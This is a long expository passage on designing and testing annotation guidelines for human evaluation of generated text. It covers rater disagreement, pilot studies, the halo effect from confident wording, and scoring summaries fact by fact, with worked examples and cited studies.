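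Raters' private rules are most harmful when they shift a system's average score. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) measured shifts in averages directly, using 300 news articles. Each of 354 Americans rated six articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, the researchers randomly gave each rater one of three definitions from the literature, in a short or long version.

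The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the term was defined as biased word choice, 3.40 when it was defined as grammar that changes who seems responsible, and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. If a guideline gave only the term "linguistic bias", raters who understood it in these different ways might differ by as much as 0.8 points on average. The definitions mattered less for gender bias, where the largest gap was about 0.3, and for political and context bias, where it was about 0.2. Adding explanation and examples without changing the meaning had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, where it raised the average rating by 0.26.

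The participants found all the definitions about equally clear, so asking raters whether they understood the guideline would not have revealed that they were using different definitions. But the differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Even among people who had the same definition, alpha was just 0.39, and for linguistic bias it was 0.17.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning probably has a smaller effect, though there is little evidence. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had ten freelancers score 650 items under five versions of the same instructions, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.71. They give no figure for the same people working from a single version, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the wording. In an earlier experiment they cite, paraphrasing the guideline lowered kappa from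 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters had confirmed that the task was the same.

### Guidelines that push every rater the same way

A guideline can also influence raters through its examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test questions for language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one simple pattern, such as opening with "How long". About 60% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern.

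To check whether the task itself might call for such questions, Parmar and colleagues ran a small test in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. For the dataset about how long events last, 68% of questions used "how long" with examples and 38% without. For the other dataset, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without.

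These people wrote questions, not ratings, so the result applies only indirectly to rating studies. It does show that people copy features of an example that the researchers never meant as part of the rule. If all the example summaries in a guideline happen to be short, raters may give long summaries lower scores.

Schoch and colleagues describe how cues in questions and guidelines could favour a particular system. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent. A researcher whose system ends every sentence with a full stop might mention in the guideline that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. Another researcher might illustrate good writing with sentences that resemble their own system's output because they have read so much of it.

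All of these cases are hypothetical, and the paper is an opinion piece whose support comes from other fields. In a 2012 experiment on computer interfaces, Dell and colleagues found that people tended to prefer whichever design they believed the interviewer had made, even when it was inferior. Nobody can tell how often this happens in studies of generated text, because few researchers publish the questions they ask raters. Schoch and colleagues found the wording for only eight of 51 human evaluations from 2019 and 2020.

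### Is disagreement an error?

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of the disagreement between raters is not a fault. Plank reserves "error" for slips, such as lapses of attention, and uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when people are doing their best. These differences may arise because the item is ambiguous, the question is subjective, or several answers are correct. For example, if someone asks a friend "Everything ok?" and the friend replies "I'm just mad at my agent", raters could reasonably disagree about whether the reply means yes or no.

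Plank cites a study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in the labels for at least 20% of its data. Taking a majority vote discards this information, so Plank wants researchers to release each rater's labels. Plank accepts that telling variation from error is still unsolved.

The chief executive example shows why the argument does not justify every unclear guideline. Rater 1 and Rater 2 can agree that the added fact is true and that the story doesn't mention it. They gave different answers because they were answering different questions, so their split is evidence about the guideline, not the summary. If both had been deciding whether the extra fact made the summary more useful, a split would have been real variation in Plank's sense.

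Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one written rule. Someone studying public attitudes to hate speech needs the descriptive kind, while a company enforcing its content policy needs the prescriptive kind. Röttger and colleagues don't recommend one over the other, but they object to studies that don't choose, because the resulting labels neither measure opinion properly nor follow one standard.

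Both kinds of guideline have drawbacks. No prescriptive guideline can cover every case, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Somebody also has to decide whose view becomes the rule, which may exclude minorities, although people can challenge a written rule. Descriptive studies need far more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people to judge 15 texts. Most evaluations of generated text use only a handful of raters, so few researchers could defend a vague guideline by saying they were surveying opinion.

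In 2022, Padmakumar and He asked crowdworkers to choose the better of two image captions. Their guideline, which Ruan and colleagues reprint, describes "better" as a subjective judgement but also as "descriptive and/or figurative". Asking for a subjective judgement is legitimate, but the "and/or" means that a rater who likes plain description and one who likes metaphor can both follow the guideline and choose opposite captions. If one system wins, readers can't tell whether raters preferred its description or its figurative language.

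### When one rater sees two right answers

Sometimes the same person finds more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They study how researchers check AI judges against human ratings, and they argue that the usual practice of making raters pick a single answer hides it. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, contains a model of what happens to a rater's view on the way to the final data:

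O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each set of answers: only "error", only "no error", or either. E contains the probabilities that a slip changes the set a rater reports. F contains the probabilities of choosing each answer when the rater may give only one. O is the share of raters who give each answer, which is all the researcher sees.

Suppose raters make no mistakes when checking a summary for errors, and 30% accept only "error", 30% accept only "no error", and 40% would accept either. If those who would accept either choose "error" four times in five, 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 62% of all raters choose "error". If they choose it one time in five, the share is 38%. The majority answer changes even though no rater's opinion of the summary has changed.

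A researcher who sees only the 62% can't tell this case from one in which 62% of raters are certain there is an error. The researcher could distinguish the two by letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option that the guideline reserves for cases where both answers seem reasonable.

To keep the model simple, Guerdan and colleagues assume that E and F are the same for every rater. This assumption fails when raters follow private rules. One rater may count every doubtful case as an error, while another may count none of them as errors. Adding an instruction for doubtful cases to the guideline would make their choices more similar, but the cases themselves would remain just as doubtful.

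### When an open guideline is a choice

Researchers can reasonably leave a guideline open when they want to know what people think. They then need to ask for personal views, recruit enough people from the population they are studying, and report the spread of answers as well as the average. An open guideline is a flaw when they present the average as a measure of a quality they never defined.

Leaving some criteria open to interpretation has no benefit. Whether the source supports a statement, or whether a summary includes a listed fact, usually has a definite answer once the rule is written down. Helpfulness and tone depend more on the reader, so it makes sense to leave those judgments to the rater. The guidelines still need to specify exactly what the rater is judging, including who the text is for and what those readers want to do with it.

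In the hate speech experiment, agreement was about equally low among the people who gave their personal views and those who had the short definition. Low agreement in the first group shows how much people's views differ, but in the second it is a failure, because that group was supposed to apply a single standard.

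## How to write and test a guideline

A researcher who wants raters to apply a single standard has to write its rules down, then check that people who had no part in the writing apply them as intended. The work goes in this order:

1. State what the ratings will decide.
2. Define each criterion and what it excludes.
3. Write decision rules for boundary cases.
4. Add positive, negative and borderline examples.
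5. Say what to do with ties and with items that nobody can judge.
6. Pilot the guideline on a small set of items.
7. Revise it where its wording caused disagreement.
8. Freeze the text and give it a version number before the real ratings begin.

### Rewriting a poor guideline

Take this invented instruction for rating news summaries:

> Rate the factual accuracy of the summary from 1 to 5. A good summary is accurate, with no hallucinations and no important omissions. Use your judgement.

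Suppose the researchers want to know which of two systems more often adds material that the source story doesn't support. They need the share of summaries with such additions, and they can't get that from an average on a five-point scale. So under the rewritten guideline, raters sort summaries into categories.

The next step is to write the definition. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) is a standard form for recording how a study collected its ratings, and one of its questions is useful here: do raters judge the output in its own right, against the input, or against something outside the system, such as real-world knowledge? In this case, they should judge it against the input. The definition should drop "accurate" and "hallucinations", because either word can mean "false" or "not in the story". It should also drop "no important omissions", because omissions are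 a separate error and need their own question if they matter.

Raters told to "use your judgement" tend to make up their own rules. The researchers therefore write rules for the cases most likely to divide raters, choosing each rule to fit the study's purpose. They also have raters report a summary with two natural readings separately from a story that failed to load, because the ambiguity is a finding about the system and the loading failure is a fault in the study. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart if raters had only a "don't know" button.

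The new version reads:

> We will use your answers to measure how often two systems write summaries that their source story does not support. Read the story, then the summary, and choose one answer.
>
> - Supported: the story supports every statement in the summary.
> - Unsupported: at least one statement contradicts the story or goes beyond it.
> - Two readings: a statement has two natural readings, and the story supports only one of them. If another statement is clearly unsupported, choose "Unsupported".
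> - Cannot judge: the story or the summary is missing or unreadable.
>
> Use only the story, even if you know more about the subject. Ignore missing information, style and grammar.
>
> - A true fact that the story does not mention is unsupported.
> - A rounded number is supported if it would not mislead a reader.
> - If the story reports something as a person's claim, a summary that presents it as fact is unsupported.
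> - A statement that repeats a mistake in the story is supported.

All the examples use the same short news story: "Harbour Foods said on Monday that its chief executive, Ana Ruiz, will step down in June. A union leader said the company plans to cut 4,800 jobs."

| Summary | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz will step down as head of Harbour Foods in June. | Supported | Same meaning as the story |
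| Ana Ruiz, head of Harbour Foods since 2015, will step down in June. | Unsupported | The story gives no starting date |
| Harbour Foods plans to cut nearly 5,000 jobs, a union leader said. | Supported | Harmless rounding |
| Harbour Foods plans to cut 4,800 jobs. | Unsupported | Presents the union leader's claim as fact |
| Ana Ruiz will step down after a union leader spoke of job cuts. | Two readings | "After" may give only the order of events, or imply a cause |

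People copy incidental features of examples, so the supported and unsupported summaries are similar in length and style, and neither of the systems being tested wrote them.

When raters choose the better of two summaries, the guideline should specify whether they may call a tie and how small a difference must be to count as one. Otherwise some raters will call a tie whenever they hesitate, and others will always pick a winner.

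The rewritten guideline is still a draft. Its weakest phrase is "would not mislead a reader", which two careful people could well apply differently.

### Asking raters to find the gaps

People who write a guideline know what they meant by it, which makes its gaps hard for them to see. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had crowdworkers look for the gaps before labelling began. Their example was the question "Is there a dog in this image?", and their method, FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL, has three stages:

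- FIND: workers read the question and search the web for an image that it doesn't settle. They add a short tag naming the difficulty, such as "toy dog".
- RESOLVE: the researcher picks some of these images and decides whether each one counts. The software adds those decisions to the instructions.
- LABEL: workers label the real images under the expanded instructions. If a sample of their labels is poor, the researcher can repeat the earlier stages.

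Workers found cases that the researchers hadn't thought of. One sent a photograph of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also covers small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see earlier suggestions, 14 of 15 suggestions were valid, compared with 9 of 15 when they worked alone. The number of useful, distinct cases rose only from four to five.

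To test the final stage, Pradhan and colleagues used 40 images and three questions, about dogs, fake dogs and toy dogs. They gave each question two meanings, one less intuitive than the other, which made six tasks. Under the less intuitive meaning of "dog", for instance, wolves and foxes counted as dogs because the imagined client was training a system to avoid animals. Nine workers labelled each image with each of five versions of the instructions.

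| Added to the question | Average accuracy over six tasks | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 48%, 93% |
| Random example images | 78% | 59%, 96% |
| Ambiguous example images | 86% | 69%, 94% |
| Tags for the ambiguous cases | 89% | 79%, 97% |
| Ambiguous images and tags | 89% | 82%, 97% |

Tags alone beat images alone in all six tasks. Pradhan and colleagues also report that tags alone worked better than tags with images, but this was true in only four of the tasks, and by at most four points.

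More raters would not have solved the problem with wolves and foxes. With random examples, workers labelled only 15% of these animals as the researcher intended, so the majority agreed on the wrong answer. Tags raised the figure to 74%. A guideline also doesn't need an example for every case, because workers extended the decisions to new ones. After learning that robot dogs didn't count, they correctly rejected stuffed toys, which no example had covered. Their accuracy was 22% with random examples and 100% with tags.

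The researchers chose test images with many ambiguous cases, and their clarifications dealt with the same kinds of case. The clarifications would raise overall accuracy less in a collection where such cases are rare.

Pradhan and colleagues expect their method to work beyond images, though they tested only images. The tags should carry over to text easily because they are already verbal rules, and "true fact missing from the story: unsupported" works like "robot dog: no". The search has to change, because raters can't readily find ambiguous summaries on the web. They could instead look for ambiguous examples in a sample of real outputs from every system, or write their own. Text examples also take longer to review than pictures, which is another reason to prefer short tags. The RESOLVE stage suits only criteria that a researcher can settle by rule, such as support in the source, and not matters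 of opinion, such as helpfulness.

### Sorting disagreements in a pilot

Once the guideline is drafted, a pilot tests whether people apply it in the same way. Elangovan and colleagues recommend asking people who know the task to rate a set of items independently, and treating low agreement as a possible sign that the guideline is faulty. Working independently matters because raters who confer can agree on how to rate a doubtful case, which hides the gap in the guideline.

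*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items. If a kind of boundary case occurs in a share *p* of the items, a random pilot of *n* items has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one. With 50 items, that chance is 92% for a case that occurs in 5% of items but only 39% for one that occurs in 1%. Researchers can add difficult items to catch the rare cases, but agreement on those items will understate agreement in the main study.

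Before any discussion, each rater should write a reason for each doubtful answer and point to the rule behind it. The researchers can then sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater corrects it on rereading | Leave the guideline alone |
| Overlooked rule | The guideline already settles the case | Remind the rater, or move the rule if several people missed it |
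| Missing or ambiguous rule | Both raters can defend their answers from the text | Edit the guideline |
| Missing knowledge | A rater can't follow the subject | Find another rater or supply background |
| Ambiguous item | Each rater accepts that the other's answer is reasonable | Keep the disagreement |

Pradhan and colleagues describe a similar division in earlier work by Bragg and Weld, who set aside items with low agreement. Bragg and Weld used the items that the guideline could settle to train workers, and the rest to improve the guideline.

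Some disagreement will remain after the revisions, and researchers may want to show that the guideline no longer causes it. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, five people labelled each item after the pilot, and all five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. Raters' written reasons are better evidence than this figure, because raters who follow private rules rarely give five different answers. If three raters count true additions as errors and two don't, they will split 3–2 every time.

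The people in a pilot also learn things from their discussions that nobody writes down. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) makes the related argument that if annotators need training, the guideline has gaps, and that what they learn in training belongs in the text. For the last round of a pilot, researchers should therefore recruit people who missed the earlier discussions and give them new items.

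### When higher agreement means worse ratings

Discussion can raise agreement by leading raters to adopt an arbitrary rule that fits the criterion worse. Suppose two raters check 100 summaries for unsupported statements. They agree that 20 contain one and that 70 don't. Each of the other ten contains a harmlessly rounded number, which only Rater 1 marks as unsupported, though the researchers meant to allow such rounding.

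The raters then adopt a rule that is easy to apply: any number that differs from the story is unsupported.

| | Agreement | Kappa | Rater 1 correct | Rater 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 90% | 0.74 | 90% | 100% |
| After the rule | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |

The raters now agree perfectly, but their ratings are worse. A rule that allowed harmless rounding would have served the study better, but raters would have had to judge what is harmless and would probably still have disagreed sometimes. A team that keeps editing its guideline until agreement peaks will therefore tend to choose rules that raters can apply mechanically over rules that suit the study.

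One protection against bad rules is to have the person responsible for the study's purpose decide each rule and write down the reason, instead of letting the raters vote. Another is to settle the answers to some clear items before the discussion begins and check every new rule against them. If no available rule fits the purpose, it is better to keep the disagreement than to remove it with a bad rule.

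### Using language models to find gaps

The closest measured evidence of this danger comes from an experiment in which language models both labelled text and edited the guideline. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. A model labelled ten documents under the original human guideline. It then looked at the most common kind of mismatch with the experts' labels, wrote a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the guideline. The cycle repeated until a revision brought no improvement, and the researchers discarded that revision.

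The revised guidelines were tested on 100 other documents from each of three datasets, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses names or marks wrong ones. The revisions raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. On one dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with minimal instructions, 0.73 with the original human guideline and 0.76 with the revised one, so most of the improvement over minimal instructions came from the original guideline. The gains from revision were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini, less consistent for GPT-5 and not significant for DeepSeek.

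New rules also caused new errors. In the ten pilot documents, GPT-5's first rule cut one kind of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but the revisions led the model to mark phrases that the experts had left unmarked. This happened even though the revision instructions included correctly labelled cases and told the model not to change them. Kim and colleagues could see these errors because they had the experts' labels. A team that measured only agreement between its raters could have missed them.

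An earlier study, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), found larger gains. Models agreed with experts more closely when given a guideline that people had revised over several rounds than when given an existing one, with kappa rising by 0.1 to 0.5. But the researchers had produced the human labels with the revised guideline, so models given the existing one were following different rules from the people they had to match. The gain shows that the wording matters, but not that the revised guideline fits the criterion better.

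Model results can also expose human mistakes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to read the individual disagreements as well as the coefficients, because the experts' label may be wrong. After each revision, they should label the items again and recalculate agreement. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual training of language models, recommends that before any labelling starts, researchers check the draft for the eight defect types that Ruan and colleagues identified.

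These measurements were made on models following guidelines, so they don't show that human raters do better with a guideline that a model has revised. For a human study, it is safer to have a model point out unclear cases and let the researchers make the decisions. The models in Kim and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may find more unclear cases.

### How long should a guideline be?

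Each round of a pilot tends to add rules, but Elangovan and colleagues warn that an overly detailed guideline is hard to remember, which slows raters down and can lower agreement. They suggest testing a guideline as designers test a product, by measuring how fast people work, how many errors they make and how easily they learn the instructions.

In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) tested popular advice on writing instructions for crowdworkers. They posted eight versions of a job extracting information from a picture. The control version broke seven pieces of advice, and each of the others followed just one, such as using bullet points. Fifteen people completed each version.

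The longest version had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91, and it lowered the share of viewers who took the job by 45 percentage points relative to the control. Wu and Quinn favour length as the explanation, but the extra words described when the researchers would reject work and refuse payment, and that alone may have put people off.

No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy, but with so few workers, only a difference of at least 32 points would have been significant. The versions that named a tool or gave examples did beat the least accurate version, by 50 and 40 points. Many workers had failed to shorten a web address as the job required, and both additions dealt with that step. Extra words seem most worthwhile when they prevent a mistake that people actually make, which a pilot can reveal.

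Wu and Quinn didn't test whether simple vocabulary or logical order improves guidelines, although Elangovan and colleagues cite this study as showing that both do. Wu and Quinn showed workers screenshots of 135 other jobs, which the workers didn't do, and asked about the wording, the order and how confident they would be of answering correctly. Workers expressed more confidence about jobs whose wording and order they rated highly.

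*Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) also measured impressions. Five workers rated the clarity of each of about 7,100 job descriptions. Longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings, and jobs with long words in their titles tended to get lower ones. This is compatible with the result on length, since people can find a long description clear and still choose a shorter job. The researchers also surveyed 100 workers, and about 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear jobs they came across, so raters who finish the work without complaint haven't necessarily understood it.

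A sensible layout puts the question, the definition and the boundary rules on one page beside the item, with a link to further examples. Researchers can cut any rule that doesn't settle a case in the pilot or one they expect to come up.

### Freezing and publishing the text

After the last pilot round, the researchers finalize the wording and give it a version number. They leave the pilot items out of the main results because the raters have discussed the answers. A log should record the date of each version, what changed and why, and the agreement between raters before and after the change.

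If a serious gap in the guideline appears during the main study, the researchers can either finish under the old version and report the gap, or issue a new version and have raters judge every affected item again. Editing the guideline without a record is the worst response. If raters judge most of system A's summaries before the edit and most of system B's after it, the change of rule will look like a difference between the systems.

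Readers need the final guideline exactly as the raters saw it, including the examples and answer options. The Human Evaluation Datasheet covers the rest of the design. It has 29 questions about the experiment, covering the systems, the sample of outputs, the raters, the method of collecting ratings and ethical approval. It has 17 more about each criterion, including the exact name and definition that raters saw, the number of points on the scale, and whether raters compared outputs side by side or judged them one at a time.

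Early users found the form mostly straightforward but time-consuming, and Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that it mainly benefits later researchers. In 2021, both the laboratories repeating published evaluations and the original researchers filled it in, so the organisers could compare each pair of studies point by point for differences that might explain a changed result. Researchers can also preregister a study by completing the form before they collect ratings, so that readers can see whether the definition of a criterion changed later.

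## Task difficulty, presentation and breaking a judgement into parts

Even with a clear guideline, checking a text can take more effort than raters are able or willing to give. This is more common with long texts. To judge whether a long summary is faithful, for example, a rater may have to compare 200 words with a source of several thousand. Mei and colleagues sorted about 9,200 papers from leading language-processing conferences, and by their counts the share that study long-form generation rose from 32% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

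People who can't check everything tend to judge something easier, such as whether the text reads well. Suppose two systems write summaries of 20 statements each, and four statements in every summary are false. A rater has time to check five statements per summary and finds one false on average. System A sounds confident, so the rater accepts the other 15 statements as true. System B sounds hesitant, so the rater marks a third of the other 15 as false. The rater reports an error rate of 5% for A and 30% for B, although the true rate is 20% for both. Other raters who take the same shortcut will get the same result.

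### The halo effect and confident wording

The halo effect occurs when a person's overall impression influences how they judge specific qualities. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described it in 1977, and Elangovan and colleagues use it to explain why raters mistake fluent text for accurate text. They expect it to do most harm when a criterion calls for detailed inspection but raters give only a general score. Nine of the 19 medical papers they sampled measured factual correctness and completeness with only a general score.

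Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of a halo effect when crowdworkers checked pairs of language model responses for ten kinds of error. In some pairs, the researchers had swapped in a response to a different request. Irrelevance doesn't make a response false, and the guideline told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a low opinion of the response and then expected to find errors in it.

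Their main experiment varied the tone of the text. Hidden instructions told five models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Other responses had no such instruction or varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers, whom the guideline told to look facts up online, marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error:

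| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive responses as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least. The researchers rated them in the opposite order. They noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 responses per style, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to plausibly be due to chance. Carelessness is also a poor explanation, because crowdworkers from the same site scored the misplaced response below its partner more than 97% of the time in the first experiment.

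*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other cues. Its evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual errors. They also described their mental workload as overwhelming. The study combined scores with an analysis of the evaluators' reasoning, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't repeat the test of assertive wording.

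Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested more directly whether raters answer an easier question than the one they are asked. Crowdworkers scored news summaries from 12 systems on a scale of 1 to 5. In one version, they read the article and scored how well the summary covered its important information. In another, they scored how much they liked the summary without seeing the article. The systems' average scores in the two versions correlated at 0.93.

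Both sets of scores also rose with the length of the summaries. That alone doesn't prove that raters took a shortcut, because a longer summary has room for more of the important information. The individual ratings are stronger evidence. For four raters with enough data, a rater's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with the scores they gave without the article, which reflect their general taste in summaries. The correlation with other raters' coverage scores was only 0.19.

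### Splitting a judgement into facts

One way to block these shortcuts is to replace the overall score with small questions that raters can answer only by checking. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which text to split. To measure coverage, split a reference summary that contains what the output should say. To measure accuracy, split the output itself.
2. Write each fact as a short statement that makes sense on its own.
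3. Ask raters for a yes or no on each fact: does the output contain it, or does the source support it?
4. Divide the number of yes answers by the number of facts.

The idea goes back to the Pyramid method of 2004. As *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes it, Pyramid takes facts from several reference summaries and gives more weight to those that appear in more of them.

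In an invented example, the reference summary reads: "Harbour Foods said on Monday that its chief executive, Ana Ruiz, will step down in June. The finance director, Tom Hale, will replace her for six months while the board looks for a successor. Profits fell last year, and a union leader said the company plans to cut jobs."

A system writes: "Harbour Foods chief executive Ana Ruiz is leaving in June after a poor year for profits. Finance director Tom Hale will take over. A union leader said the company plans to cut jobs."

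Asked to score completeness from 1 to 5, Rater 1 gives a 4 because the main news is there, and Rater 2 gives a 2 because the plans for a successor are missing. They then judge ten facts:

| Fact | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Harbour Foods | yes | yes |
| 2. She will step down | yes | yes |
| 3. She will leave in June | yes | yes |
| 4. The company announced this on Monday | no | no |
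| 5. Tom Hale is finance director | yes | yes |
| 6. Hale will replace her | yes | yes |
| 7. Hale will serve for six months | no | no |
| 8. The board is looking for a successor | no | no |
| 9. Profits fell last year | yes | no |
| 10. A union leader said the company plans to cut jobs | yes | yes |

The two raters agree on nine facts and differ only on whether "a poor year for profits" means that profits fell. Their completeness scores are now 70% and 60%, a tenth of the scale apart, whereas their earlier scores of 4 and 2 were half the scale apart.

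The scores are closer partly because every fact counts for a tenth, so the raters no longer decide how much each omission matters. Random slips also partly cancel out. If two raters differ at random on one fact in ten, their scores typically differ by 10 percentage points with ten facts and by 5 with forty. But if they differ because Rater 1 is always more generous about vague wording, the differences don't cancel out, and the expected gap stays at 10 points however many facts there are.

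### Does splitting improve agreement?

Liu and colleagues used this method to build RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 human judgements of summaries. They split each reference summary into "atomic content units", writing one unit for the main point of each sentence and further units for its other facts, with just enough context to make sense. Crowdworkers who had passed a test then marked which units each system's summary contained. For comparison, workers from the same pool rated from 1 to 5 how closely summaries of 100 articles matched the references.

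*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) split long summaries into clauses to measure whether they were faithful to their sources. Three raters judged each of 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and medical papers, either as a whole or clause by clause. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on answers to patients' questions. Six physicians rated answers from doctors and two language models, with three physicians per answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, using a graded scale for both.

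| Study and criterion | Measure | Whole text | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, match with the reference | alpha | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Krishna and colleagues, faithfulness to stories | spread between raters, out of 100 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Krishna and colleagues, faithfulness to medical papers | spread between raters, out of 100 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Bologna and colleagues, medical correctness | kappa | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
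| Bologna and colleagues, relevance | kappa | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Bologna and colleagues, mention of risks | kappa | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

(Spread is a standard deviation, so a lower figure means closer agreement. The ranges for the physicians reflect two ways of combining sentence ratings.)

Splitting helped most where a rater could compare one statement with a source or with medical knowledge, but it made agreement on relevance much worse. Bologna and colleagues suggest that relevance depends on several sentences together, and the physicians said judging single sentences was harder when context mattered.

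Some of the improvements are less clear-cut than they look. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary scores from an earlier study with other raters, so the raters changed along with the method. The spread between raters can also be small just because every summary scored about the same. However, the clause-by-clause scores also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics match human judgement, which they would not have done if they had shown no real differences between summaries. In RoSE, the layout changed too, since workers giving 1-to-5 scores saw all the systems' summaries in one task. The physicians' study used a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone, so it can stay high when nearly every sentence is correct.

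Judging an answer in parts takes longer. The physicians spent 460 seconds on an answer when they judged up to six of its sentences and 239 seconds when they judged it as a whole. They also found the sentence task more demanding, although they felt more successful at it. Judging a random selection of parts saves time. In the physicians' study, scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. In Krishna and colleagues' study, scores from half the clauses reproduced the full ranking of summaries fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. These correlations are high partly because the full scores include the same judgements as the partial ones.

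### Rubric items

Many evaluations of chat models now split the judgement into a rubric, a list of separate requirements that a good response should meet. Raters can still interpret a requirement differently. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two independent sets of labels for 50 items. Kappa was 0.87 for whether the response sounded natural, but only 0.62 for factual accuracy and 0.51 for whether its length was right. The disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether an omission counts as a factual error, a gap in the guideline that splitting the judgement didn't close. One set of labels came from the people who wrote the test items, so these figures are more a check on the labels than an estimate of how well two ordinary raters would agree.

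A rubric can also list the wrong things. In a test from *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters chose the better of two responses for 100 requests, using rubrics written either by people or by a language model. With the model-written rubrics, they picked the correct response only 61% of the time, significantly less often than with the human-written ones. Guessing would give 50%. A language model doing the same task was correct 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the model-written ones.

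### What splitting loses

Scoring a summary fact by fact does not measure coherence, because shuffling the sentences can make the summary unreadable without changing its score. Coherence therefore needs a separate rating of the whole text. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and warn that their results may not apply to coherence or to choosing the important points.

Splitting a summary into separate facts can also remove a false implication, so raters never judge it. For example, "Ana Ruiz will step down after a union leader spoke of job cuts" suggests that the union leader's remarks led to her departure. Splitting it produces two supported facts, that she will step down and that a union leader spoke of job cuts, and neither includes the suggested cause.

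The person who writes the facts also decides how much each part of the story counts. Suppose a second writer merges facts 1 to 3 in the example above into one ("chief executive Ana Ruiz will step down in June") and also merges facts 5 and 6. The system's summary now scores 57% from Rater 1 and 43% from Rater 2, down from 70% and 60%. Another system's summary, which contains only facts 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, scores 50% on the original list of ten facts and 71% on the merged list of seven. It ranks behind the first system on the original list and ahead of it on the merged one, even though the summaries and the raters' readings are the same in both cases.

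Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write different units, but argue that this shouldn't bias comparisons because every system is scored against the same list. The example shows how it still can, if one system tends to include the kind of detail that the writer splits finely. *QAPyramid* (2024) makes the related criticism that content units have no systematic definition, so their content and size vary between writers. Researchers could test whether a ranking depends on the split by having a second person write units for some of the references and scoring the systems again.

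Equal weights are a choice too. The fact score rewards long summaries, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a version with a penalty:

penalized score = fact score × exp((1 − L) / α), when L is above 1

Here L is the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Two systems, GSum and GLOBAL, wrote summaries averaging 78 and 56 words. GSum scored 44.5 and GLOBAL 36.4 before the penalty, which reduced their scores to 34.9 and 34.1. Whether readers prefer the extra facts or the shorter text depends on what they need.

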